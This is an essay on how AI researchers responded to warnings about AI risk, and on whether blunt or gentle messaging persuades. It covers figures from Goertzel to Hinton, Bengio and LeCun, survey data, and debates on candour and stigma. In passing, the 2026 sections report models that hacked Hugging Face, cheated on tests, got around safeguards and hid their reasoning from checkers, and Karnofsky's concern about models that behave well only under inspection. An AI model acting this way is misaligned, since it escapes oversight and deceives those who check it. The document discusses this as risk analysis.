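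- Human values are so complex and fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon lose them. He thought they were robust, since they already take many forms and have changed throughout history.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop. He thought this possible, but very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual.
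- If this happens to an AI without a provably safe design, the result will probably have no respect for people's right to exist. He had no firm view of the odds and expected experiments with early systems to improve everyone's guesses.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true, and that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. But he complained that the institute's supporters had shown only that something frightening was possible and were treating it as likely.

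He also thought the remedy was impossible. A proof of safety would depend on our current understanding of physics, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a mathematically exact goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He wanted to build childlike AIs, study how they behaved and then decide what to do, which might include pausing. The institute's supporters were asking him to give up his life's work until someone produced a proof he believed was impossible. Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that people will resist a warning when they believe its remedy is impossible.

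### Did Goertzel object to the tone?

The comments clearly annoyed Goertzel, who says they were the reason he wrote the post. He remarked that although his own ideas were radical, he did not tell whole research fields that their success would kill everybody. He answered the Holocaust comment with a similar accusation, joking that anyone who held back beneficial AGI was "killing my grandma", because AGI could cure diseases. But most of the post is about the four premises and the idea of provable safety. He praised the institute's conferences and remained one of its advisers.

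Goertzel separated the two complaints in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a published exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. He blamed "zealots" for the nasty comments and said that he liked and respected the institute's leaders. His main complaint was that some of the institute's core positions seemed to him almost certainly wrong and that nobody had written down a clear case for them. When he asked for one, people told him to study Yudkowsky's blog posts until he found it there. One of the institute's staff had promised him a rigorous version but had not delivered it.

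Muehlhauser largely conceded the point. He wished Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a careful academic paper ten years earlier, and said he was now producing such papers as fast as he could.

A reasoned reply can still be defensive, because people who feel attacked are good at finding reasons. But Goertzel stayed friends with people at the institute and conceded more than a purely defensive person would. In 2015 he also reviewed Bostrom's much more measured book and still rejected its main conclusions. We would expect this if he had disagreed with the argument all along, although lock-in would produce the same result.

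The institute's exchange with Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, is useful because it was polite throughout. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Muehlhauser recommended speeding up research on AI safety and slowing down research on AI capabilities. Wang called this wrong. He believed that an intelligent system's goals change with experience, so its safety would depend mainly on its education. He compared asking for a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who would never become criminals. He was happy for the institute to promote its own research, but he did not think anyone had the evidence to ask others to slow theirs.

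Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would say the same about research to make bird flu deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison, and within two weeks he wrote that further attempts to convince each other would be inefficient. One reader complained that Muehlhauser's jargon and links to his community's blog were off-putting and might seem condescending, but Wang's stated objections were to the demand and the theory of intelligence behind it.

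In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel explained why the demand mattered so much. He pointed out that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's project takes either an ironclad argument or "a lot of hysteria".

Wang also reported that AGI researchers had ignored the idea of friendly AI because nobody had bothered to criticise it. That sounds more like indifference than resentment, even in the small community that knew the institute best. Some AI developers there were more receptive. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had advised other developers in a conference talk to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

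An anonymous commenter under the second Goertzel dialogue, who thought the institute incompetent, made an unusually clear prediction of lock-in. If AI did turn out to be dangerous, the commenter wrote, somebody would eventually make a valid argument for drastic measures, and people would dismiss it because it resembled what the institute had been saying for years.

### From killer robots to "beneficial AI"

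Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. That autumn Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking said AI could end the human race. Journalists often set these famous outsiders against the people who built AI. Alexander's examples include the headlines "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better" and "The Case Against Killer Robots From A Guy Actually Building AI".

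Some researchers had a reason to dislike this coverage even if it did not accuse them of anything, because talk of demons, like a sales pitch, exaggerates what AI can do. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, referring to periods when the field promised too much and lost its funding.

The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks, took a different approach. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico, then published an open letter recommending research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention extinction, blame anyone or suggest slowing down. Its best-known line was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An accompanying list of research priorities did discuss losing control of superintelligent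 systems, but alongside unemployment and the legal liability of driverless cars.

Leading researchers signed it, including LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. So did Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer the Expert Survey because of its questions about extinction. According to Slate Star Codex, the three founders of DeepMind signed too. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, one of the founders' conditions was that Google set up an ethics board to look into these issues.

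The letter shows that the institute's earlier warnings had not made researchers unwilling to engage with the subject. It is much weaker evidence that milder language changes minds, because the organisers had also weakened the claim and the demand enough for a sceptic to accept both. Money may also have helped. Within days Musk pledged $10 million for the research, and that summer the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects. In Darwin's history of cryonics, spinal patients likewise found that scientists welcome outsiders who bring funding.

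### How far apart were the two camps?

Alexander wrote his essay in May 2015 to rebut the claim that no real AI researcher was worried. He listed ten living, highly regarded researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or about superhuman AI arriving soon. They included Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning.

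Because he picked these people for their opinions, the list cannot show how common the opinions were. Not everyone on it regarded superhuman AI as a threat. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of intelligent machines succeeding humanity. But the list does show that some established scientists had not turned against the subject. David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, even used the Singularity Institute's term, writing that it seemed prudent to consider "friendly AI".

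Alexander also read the sceptics closely and found that they kept arguing that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. The leading advocates of work on AI risk agreed on both points. Both sides also thought that a few bright people should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic, though sceptics put more emphasis on not panicking and advocates on starting the work. LeCun himself said at the time that we should think about even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising and design precautions, although there was "quite a bit of time".

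Alexander concluded that the camps differed mainly over when to start preparing. The answer depended on whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, a possibility he doubted most researchers had understood. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute summed up the common ground as the view that hype is bad and research into risks is good.

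The camps were close partly because the advocates Alexander had in mind were asking only for more research, which hardly anyone loses by. Their agreement in 2015 is therefore weak evidence of how researchers would react to a demand to slow down.

The argument could turn personal even when the demands were modest. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led an AI research institute in Seattle, published an article in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He had surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 67.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

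Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni's survey had no question about threats to humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom's survey did include such a question, and more than half of the respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Etzioni apologised for the Trump comparison, having already apologised to Bostrom privately, but did not change his mind.

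In this quarrel the insult came from the sceptical side and was aimed at Bostrom, a philosopher who had neither predicted that superintelligence was near nor accused researchers of murder. His measured style did not prevent this, although Russell's standing probably helped the reply get a hearing.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton did not dismiss the danger when he discussed it with The New Yorker in 2015. He was pessimistic about how governments would use AI, but he did not expect human-level systems before 2070 and said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet" to give up.

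In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In other interviews, he said he had changed his mind partly because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but seemed to hold far more knowledge than any one person, so its method of learning might be better than the brain's. He also said that digital systems could share what they learned by copying it, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

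In spring 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He described his change of mind in an essay on his website that August. He had expected human-level AI to take at least a few decades, but ChatGPT led him to think it might be 5 to 20 years away. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to guarantee control over such a system.

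Bengio also acknowledged his earlier resistance. He had come across the argument through Russell's 2019 book and some of his own students but had not given it much attention. He wrote that accepting it was painful because it made him question the value of his life's work. He was defensive without having been insulted. A chatbot that spoke fluently about almost anything overcame his resistance after a courteous book by an eminent colleague had failed to.

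Neither man said that a gentler tone had persuaded him. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, and scientists may prefer to credit the evidence, but the timing supports their accounts. Both had been hearing mild versions of the warning since 2015 at the latest, and they changed their minds within months of seeing the new systems.

### The AI companies in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Days later more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means of slowing development. According to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers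 of AI firms calls on US govt* (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

The signatories' comments were largely about how fast AI was improving. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress had repeatedly surprised her during her ten years in the field, even as she kept revising her predictions. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, was much blunter than the statement itself. *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* (Shivam, 2026) quotes his warning of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

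Careful wording probably still helped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the drafters had made the letter easy to sign by not spelling out the threat to human existence and by asking for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown. He wanted more explicit language but thought fewer people would have signed. If he is right, the wording made more people willing to declare their concern in public, but this doesn't show that it made anyone more concerned.

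On 24 November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026), they worried mainly that training by reward can teach models to cheat on tests and get around safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or invent explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

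These people were describing what they had seen in tests. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, wrote that attitudes among the laboratory staff he knew had begun to shift in June, which he attributed to increasingly persistent and capable models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026) notes that he relied on personal experience. The Axios sources are also not a representative sample of AI researchers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 largely over safety concerns, so many of its staff were worried before they joined.

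Amodei's position on slowing AI shifted during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised "doomerism", a term he used partly for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for laws to block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he still considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

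Amodei disliked the way some people talked about doom, but he still adopted a weaker form of their demand ten months later, which a strong version of lock-in would not lead us to expect. The announcement may have been partly good business, since Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% that day. Amodei had also taken the danger seriously for years, so his case is more about accepting a demand than coming to believe in the risk.

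### The researchers who stayed opposed

LeCun, by contrast, had recommended precautions in 2015, but in 2026 he said that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Amodei was "deluded", according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He blamed the Hugging Face incident on people who had failed to isolate the systems properly. El Destape's *Está delirando* (2026) adds that he thought warnings of extinction were counterproductive because they frightened the public, and that he worried more about big companies shaping regulation to keep out competitors.

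LeCun's main reason is technical. He said at a lecture in Paris in September that language models are very limited and will not lead to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). Someone who believes this would not see an impressive new language model as a reason to fear extinction. LeCun has also founded a company to develop a different kind of AI that learns an internal model of the physical world, so he has a commercial interest in this belief, just as Amodei has one in the power of language models.

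Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, was also unmoved. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that such talk did great harm when it dominated public debate. Asked whether Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reflected a real concern among young researchers, he said no. He described many of the worried young people at these companies as naive 25-year-olds from philosophy or the humanities who did no engineering. This is what Gieryn called boundary work, and Jordan's description is hard to reconcile with the fact that chief scientists had signed the July statement.

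LeCun made a similar argument about origins. In Paris he said that Anthropic had received early funding from a foundation linked to effective altruism, and suggested that this helped to explain the company's warnings. The anonymous commenter of 2012 had predicted something like this, that researchers would dismiss a later warning because of who gave it. But it is hard to blame LeCun's opposition on a bad first impression, because he endorsed the mild version in 2015. His language became harsher as the warnings became more prominent and people began to propose restrictions on AI.

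### Gentler words, better messengers or stronger systems?

Gentler framing and respected messengers did not make one group of leading researchers worried about AI when systems were still weak. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, convened these researchers as a panel to discuss the long-term future of AI. They were insiders talking among themselves in neutral language, and McAllester chaired the discussions on long-term control. The panel recommended some further research, but its interim report recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control.

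Results from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI give some reason to doubt that the early framing closed researchers' minds. The proportion who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In late 2023, after GPT-4 and Hinton's departure from Google, it was 70%. The new systems did affect some beliefs. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. But the median chance they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in all three surveys. Different people answered each time, so small changes mean little, but the 20-point rise in support for safety research is too large to dismiss for that reason.

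Gentler framing and better messengers may have contributed to that rise. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast the subject as ordinary machine learning by describing how learning systems might cause accidents and proposing experiments that other researchers could run. But AI also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and the survey cannot separate these causes. Hobbhahn had the same difficulty explaining why his conversations with academics became easier.

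The three explanations also depend on one another. Hinton became an effective messenger because new systems had alarmed him. The 2015 letter gave researchers a respectable way to discuss the problem, which may have made it easier for some to speak up when the systems improved. Most plausibly, gentler framing and respected messengers won support for research, while more capable systems did most to convince people that the danger might be near.

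If early framing locked in researchers' views, then among researchers with similar technical views, those who first heard the argument in a hostile form should be harder to persuade today than those who first heard it in a mild form. None of the other explanations predicts this difference. Nobody has tested this, although one could survey researchers about when and how they first heard about the risk.

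The known cases do not fit the prediction well. Looks heard the institute's warnings early and recommended them. In October 2013 leaders of the institute, since renamed MIRI, discussed strategy with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and with Amodei (MIRI, 2014), and both later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Hinton and Bengio knew the mild version for years before they acted on it. LeCun signed the mild version and later became the argument's best-known opponent.

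But these few cases overrepresent people who spoke up. There would be no record of a student who read the comments on Goertzel's blog in 2010, decided that AI safety was full of fanatics and never looked at it again.

### Did hostility cause a delay?

It is harder to rule out a weaker version of lock-in, in which early hostility kept researchers away for some years until more capable systems brought them back. Some researchers certainly kept quiet because they feared for their reputations. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London and one of the ten researchers on Alexander's list, had taken the idea of superhuman AI seriously since 2006. He said so on his website, adding that he was risking his standing in "the proper scientific circles". Russell reported that senior people who had never publicly shown concern were privately coming to think that the field should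 take the issue very seriously.

The Singularity Institute may have contributed to that fear, but films about robots, grand predictions about the coming "singularity" and AI's history of broken promises also made the subject embarrassing. The institute's vocabulary had not reached most of the field either. Even in 2022, most of the researchers Gates interviewed had not heard of AI alignment.

The institute made little effort to win the field over either. In the 2013 discussion published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he had never held out much hope for approaching a random AGI project. The rigorous paper that Goertzel asked for, and that Muehlhauser thought should have existed ten years earlier, might have done more to interest researchers than politer comments would have. It would not have persuaded everyone. Goertzel admired the clarity of a Bostrom paper that Muehlhauser pointed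 him to in 2012, but did not accept its assumptions. But a rigorous paper would have given researchers something to criticise when, by Wang's account, they were not bothering to.

Even a few years' delay could matter, because a doctoral student who took up AI safety in 2005 would have been an experienced researcher by the time of GPT-4 and could have been training their own students.

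## What is the case for speaking bluntly?

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), thinks that people who worry about AI often create the resistance they fear. He wrote in a 2025 post that there is something "fishy" about asking for annual reports to prevent extinction. He argues that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to consider whether it is true if the speaker treats it as a serious and sensible concern.

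Soares advises people to name the danger that worries them most, even if a smaller one sounds more respectable. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he was much more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

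A speaker can follow this advice about severity and confidence without blaming anyone. Soares defines courage as stating the real problem plainly, which a speaker can do while telling a senator that he is free to disagree. Soares accepts that seeming arrogant can cause a backlash. One commenter noticed that in his examples of courageous speech, the speaker mostly states his own view, while in his examples of timid speech, the speaker tells listeners what "we can all agree" on. If so, plain speech may provoke less reactance than a cautious pitch.

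Speakers can only show conviction about things they believe. A commenter who put the risk nearer 25% than 90% said he could not honestly declare that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because a badly designed halt might make things worse. He compared such a declaration to Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's regime, which they made without knowing what would replace it. Soares does not ask anyone to feign certainty, but he thinks people who disagree about the exact odds often forget to mention that they all consider the situation reckless.

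### How good is the evidence for courage?

Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Famous people seldom replied to unsolicited emails, and most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private.

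Most people who worked in AI declined as well. The backfire argument is about these people, and they may have declined out of resentment, caution about their employers or lack of interest. The endorsements show that a blunt book can impress some accomplished outsiders, but not that it impresses researchers. In Gates and Burns's study, researchers gave their lowest ratings to the talk that was most direct about extinction.

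Soares also draws on the failure of SB 1047, whose drafters he had advised to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what the bill was for, because they kept discussing competition with China and the risk of protecting big companies. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. He recalls warning at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he says this could be hindsight. He and his friend may have wanted different things from the bill.

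Listeners may also have become more receptive. One commenter who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 said that people behind the scenes had fought to keep the words "extinction" and even "AGI" out of it. He thought that by 2025 being honest no longer had any downside. Another commenter attributed the change in Washington almost entirely to more capable AI. If that is right, the guests at Soares's dinner could safely have spoken more bluntly, but doing so might have failed a few years earlier.

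The advocacy group ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, and later started briefing legislators directly about extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, its strategist Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard the argument, so advocates who worry about seeming respectable are solving the wrong problem. He reports that results improved after the change, and that in January 2026 alone the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords. A commenter replied that briefings and signatures prove little, and that he would be more impressed if many of the legislators made AI takeover one of their main issues. AI also became much more capable between the two kinds of campaign, so the comparison cannot show how much the franker message contributed.

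### Is a call for caution a betrayal?

Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, addressed the fear of antagonising AI researchers in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She examined why people who feared extinction so rarely discussed slowing AI down. One reason was that AI researchers were often their friends, and these friendships helped get safety taken seriously inside companies. She quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts at regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

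Grace objects to calling a push for caution "defection", as if it broke a promise to researchers, though she doesn't deny that they might react badly. She argues that caution serves researchers' interests too, since they presumably don't want to destroy the world and many consider the risk serious. She also argues that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. If advocates expect retaliation, she writes, they should say "we might get punished" rather than imply that they would be doing something wrong. She also suspects that researchers learn to feel betrayed when advocates describe caution as betrayal.

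Byrnes predicted that researchers would be angry, but most of these arguments address whether their anger would be justified. A researcher who is wrong to feel betrayed can still refuse to cooperate. However, Grace also predicted that many researchers would welcome caution, and that has held up fairly well. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow development.

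Grace also notes that people outside the AI safety community could campaign for slower progress, since they have no friendship with AI researchers to betray. This would protect the safety community's friendship with those researchers only if they did not blame their safety colleagues for what the outsiders said.

Her conclusion is more modest than most defenders' of bluntness. She guesses that slowing AI would be good, but says she could be persuaded either way about particular measures. She mainly asks people to think about slowing AI.

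### When listeners accept half of a warning

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worries about people who believe a warning but take in only part of it. Suppose you want to persuade a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. You start with the power, because the danger makes no sense without it. Your friend accepts that point, which is also easier to understand, but misses the danger and goes off to help the right company or country build powerful AI first.

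Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, though he doesn't name them. He worries most about governments, which are used to trying to stay ahead of rivals. The founding of the leading AI companies lends him some support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that writings about AI doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI, and concern about safety also played a part in the founding of Anthropic and DeepMind. Their founders may have understood the danger and still decided that they should be the ones to build the technology.

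Karnofsky considers the warning "AI systems could harm society" too vague to be useful, though he also thinks that shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could do harm by making important ideas annoying. He wants people to explain why an AI might turn against whoever built it, because that risk gives nobody a reason to build it first. He also wants them to explain that a system might behave well in tests only because it has learned to hide its faults. Otherwise, people may see companies fix the early, visible problems and conclude that the danger has passed.

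The explanation that Karnofsky recommends takes time, so he prefers repeated conversations between people who know each other to messages designed to spread widely. One reader complained that Karnofsky's essay relied on five or ten others and suspected that having to read so much kept critics away. This objection matters less for AI researchers, who already know how training works. In the Expert Survey, researchers gave extinction a higher probability when the question named loss of control as the cause, so Karnofsky's explanation may also make the warning more believable to them.

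### Could stigma slow AI research?

Some defenders of bluntness also want to blame people for doing wrong. In a 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral condemnation could slow AI more effectively than regulation. He expected people to turn against AI as it took their jobs, produced disturbing pornography and helped criminals to kill. He only predicted a backlash then, but he has since called for one, writing in a comment on Soares's post that advocates need "the moral courage to label other people evil when they're doing evil things".

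Miller thinks that stigma would work in several ways. Talented people would leave for computing jobs that did not shame their families. Investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would stop dealing with AI companies for fear of sharing their reputation. Governments would find it easier to pass laws and get people to obey them. His examples are chemical weapons, which countries banned after the public had seen what gas did in the First World War, and human cloning, which became taboo in the 1990s before governments banned it. The reverse happened with cannabis, which American states legalised as disapproval faded. He has also cited the movements against slavery and landmines.

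One difficulty with Miller's argument is that few people stood to make money from cloning humans or using mustard gas, whereas AI could be enormously profitable. Miller replies that the public would stop believing in those benefits once it considered AI evil. Another difficulty is that his best examples involve stigma against a practice rather than the people who carry it out. As one commenter pointed out, even campaigners against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons struggled to punish the scientists who worked on them.

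The most serious objection is that the stigma from condemnation would discourage thoughtful, public-spirited people most and leave the field to worse ones, as a reader's email published in Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)* argues. Grace reports a similar argument by Scott Alexander that criticism mostly deters careful companies, so reckless ones get to powerful AI first. Miller's own essay gives the objection some support, since he observes that fields already under stigma, such as research on intelligence, have come to consist of unusually disagreeable people who can put up with hostility.

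Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom care a lot about safety, and condemnation drives out 40% of those 300 and 10% of the rest. The field shrinks to 810 people, and the share who care a lot about safety falls from 30% to 22%. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the speed of the work or from the character of the people doing it.

Grace gives a reason to think that character matters less. If a superhuman AI would pursue its own goals no matter who switched it on, that person's good intentions would make little difference. But she adds that the real world is messier and that she would still "pay a lot to be in the room". Worried employees can also speak up. If stigma had left the AI companies without such people before 2026, the July statement would probably have had far fewer signatures.

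The discussion under Soares's post also showed how blame can end a conversation with someone who already accepts the danger. After one commenter compared staff at AI companies to a Nazi official, a researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI objected. He said he took the risk very seriously, did the work for that reason, and had preordered Soares's book, but would not accept such comparisons. Even some people who described the companies' work as an atrocity declined to call the staff evil. One explained that you cannot simply take the word back if you turn out to be wrong.

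### Describing AI as unreliable software

Others have looked for a description of the danger that researchers could endorse without risking their reputations. The best-developed proposal is *Reframing the AI Risk*, a sequel to *Reshaping the AI industry* (Ruthenis, 2022). It starts from the observation that some AI researchers privately accept the argument for AI risk but keep quiet to protect their careers. A better frame would have to be accurate, make its supporters look good and lead them to do things that reduce the risk.

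The proposal is to stop talking about superintelligent agents and treat AI systems as software without a will of its own. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network works, and the same is true of much large software. Both have unexpected faults, which become more dangerous as people rely on the systems for more. Most engineers would agree that a program no one has inspected and no one can repair should not run a power grid. A researcher could therefore argue for studying the inner workings of neural networks without mentioning robots or extinction.

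Commenters raised two main objections. One was that AI researchers would see through the new vocabulary and decide that the "paranoid AGI transhumanists" had started using euphemisms. The other was that the comparison to software bugs is misleading, because programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas training produces an AI system by a process that nobody fully understands or controls. The word "bug" suggests that the designers knew what they wanted and made a mistake.

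The frame also leaves out the danger Karnofsky most wants people to know about, that an AI might behave well during an inspection in order to misbehave later, because software without a will would not do this. A researcher recruited to fix bugs might therefore do useful work on reliability but be wrongly reassured by a clean test result. The proposal acknowledges part of this problem, that the software frame would not deal with dangerous experiments inside AI companies. It suggests first winning acceptance for the respectable version and then extending it to systems that act like agents.

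It is doubtful that the second stage would ever arrive. Marius Hobbhahn found that academics who agreed with him often redescribed their existing research as safety work, and a frame designed to require nothing of them makes that easier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used a similar frame, and some of the researchers who wrote it did go on to give far graver warnings. But they were worried before they wrote it, so their careers are not evidence that people recruited through the milder frame move on to the graver one.

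### What safety experts think went wrong

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts about their community's mistakes and found no consensus (*Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean 2024). Six thought the community communicated badly, and four of them complained that some people pushed views that were too extreme or strange. Evan Hubinger, for example, criticised the AI company Conjecture for attacking sensible policies because they did not go far enough. But David Krueger thought his colleagues were too scared to say things like "AI might take over", which he considered a clear way to get people's attention.

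The content of the arguments bothered more of them. Nine thought the community had relied too much on abstract theory and too little on experiments, and eight thought it was too cut off from other fields. Machine-learning researchers had also asked Gates and Burns for more evidence and less philosophy, which a speaker could provide bluntly or tactfully.

McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so these numbers show only how many people brought up each point. He acknowledges that nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the best-known defenders of bluntness had no chance to answer. Everyone he interviewed already took the risk at least somewhat seriously, and people the community had put off might have raised different points.

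One of the 17, Richard Ngo, thought that outsiders distrusted AI safety because its members were always seeking money, influence and positions in government. He said outsiders struggle to tell people who want power for good reasons from people who just want power. He recommended telling the public openly about the risks. This is a practical argument for candour, since an advocate caught hiding an opinion adds to that distrust.

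### When does emphasis become misleading?

Rewording a statement can change how people respond without hiding any information. In a classic experiment, 72% of participants chose a treatment for 600 patients when told it would save 200 lives, but only 22% chose it when told 400 people would die, even though readers could work out either description from the other. The mild letter to the doctoral student does hide information, because the student could not tell from it that the sender fears for everyone on Earth.

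In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, and Alfour (2023) argue that hiding your beliefs in a way that will predictably mislead people is lying. They were attacking safety advocates who privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop but publicly supported "responsible scaling policies", under which companies promise to keep building more powerful models only while their safeguards keep up. Leahy and Alfour write that, as a result, they were often told that their view was a minority one even among people who work on AI safety.

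A critic replied that campaigning for your second choice isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't deny wanting $20. Most people would probably accept this distinction. An advocate can therefore ask for very little and still be honest about how bad the danger is.

The accusation made several people defensive but drew a clear statement from one. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom the post singled out, answered that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. One of his colleagues complained that accusing people of bad faith makes it almost impossible to keep reasoning together. But Hubinger, who had already praised campaigns for a pause, responded by saying publicly that he would press a button to stop all AGI progress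 for 50 years if he had one, while still opposing a general pause as government policy.

A participant in the published discussion *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who keep their beliefs to themselves make honesty harder for everyone else, but she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. Moving to Washington had made her more sympathetic to people who work with the government.

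Messinger and Critch offer a more practical standard, which they call the onion test. An organisation may withhold information from outsiders, but what it tells them should not mislead them about the kind of information it withholds. People who join and learn more should not be shocked. The mild letter fails this test if the student joins the sender's research group and discovers that everyone there expects a catastrophe.

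Researchers are likely to discover what a mild letter omits, because advocates publish their opinions online. Suppose a mild letter recruits 30 students in 100 and a frank one recruits 20. If everyone who discovers the omission leaves, the mild letter loses its advantage once 10 of its 30 recruits find out. The disappointed students may also stop trusting other advocates, a harm this calculation does not count.

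The sender may never learn that some readers saw through the letter from the start. The essay *Deep honesty* points out that capable readers are good at noticing a sales pitch and have no reason to say so, since the writer might only respond by hiding it better. Campaigners can therefore lose some of the people they most want and still believe their message is working.

Candour may also earn some goodwill. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) found in a series of experiments that people tend to regard telling the truth as ethical, even when the speaker hasn't checked whom it might hurt, because it rules out harmful lies. They do so even though they approve of some lies told out of kindness. AI researchers may likewise prefer an advocate who always says what she thinks to one who decides each time how much they can bear to hear, though nobody has tested this.

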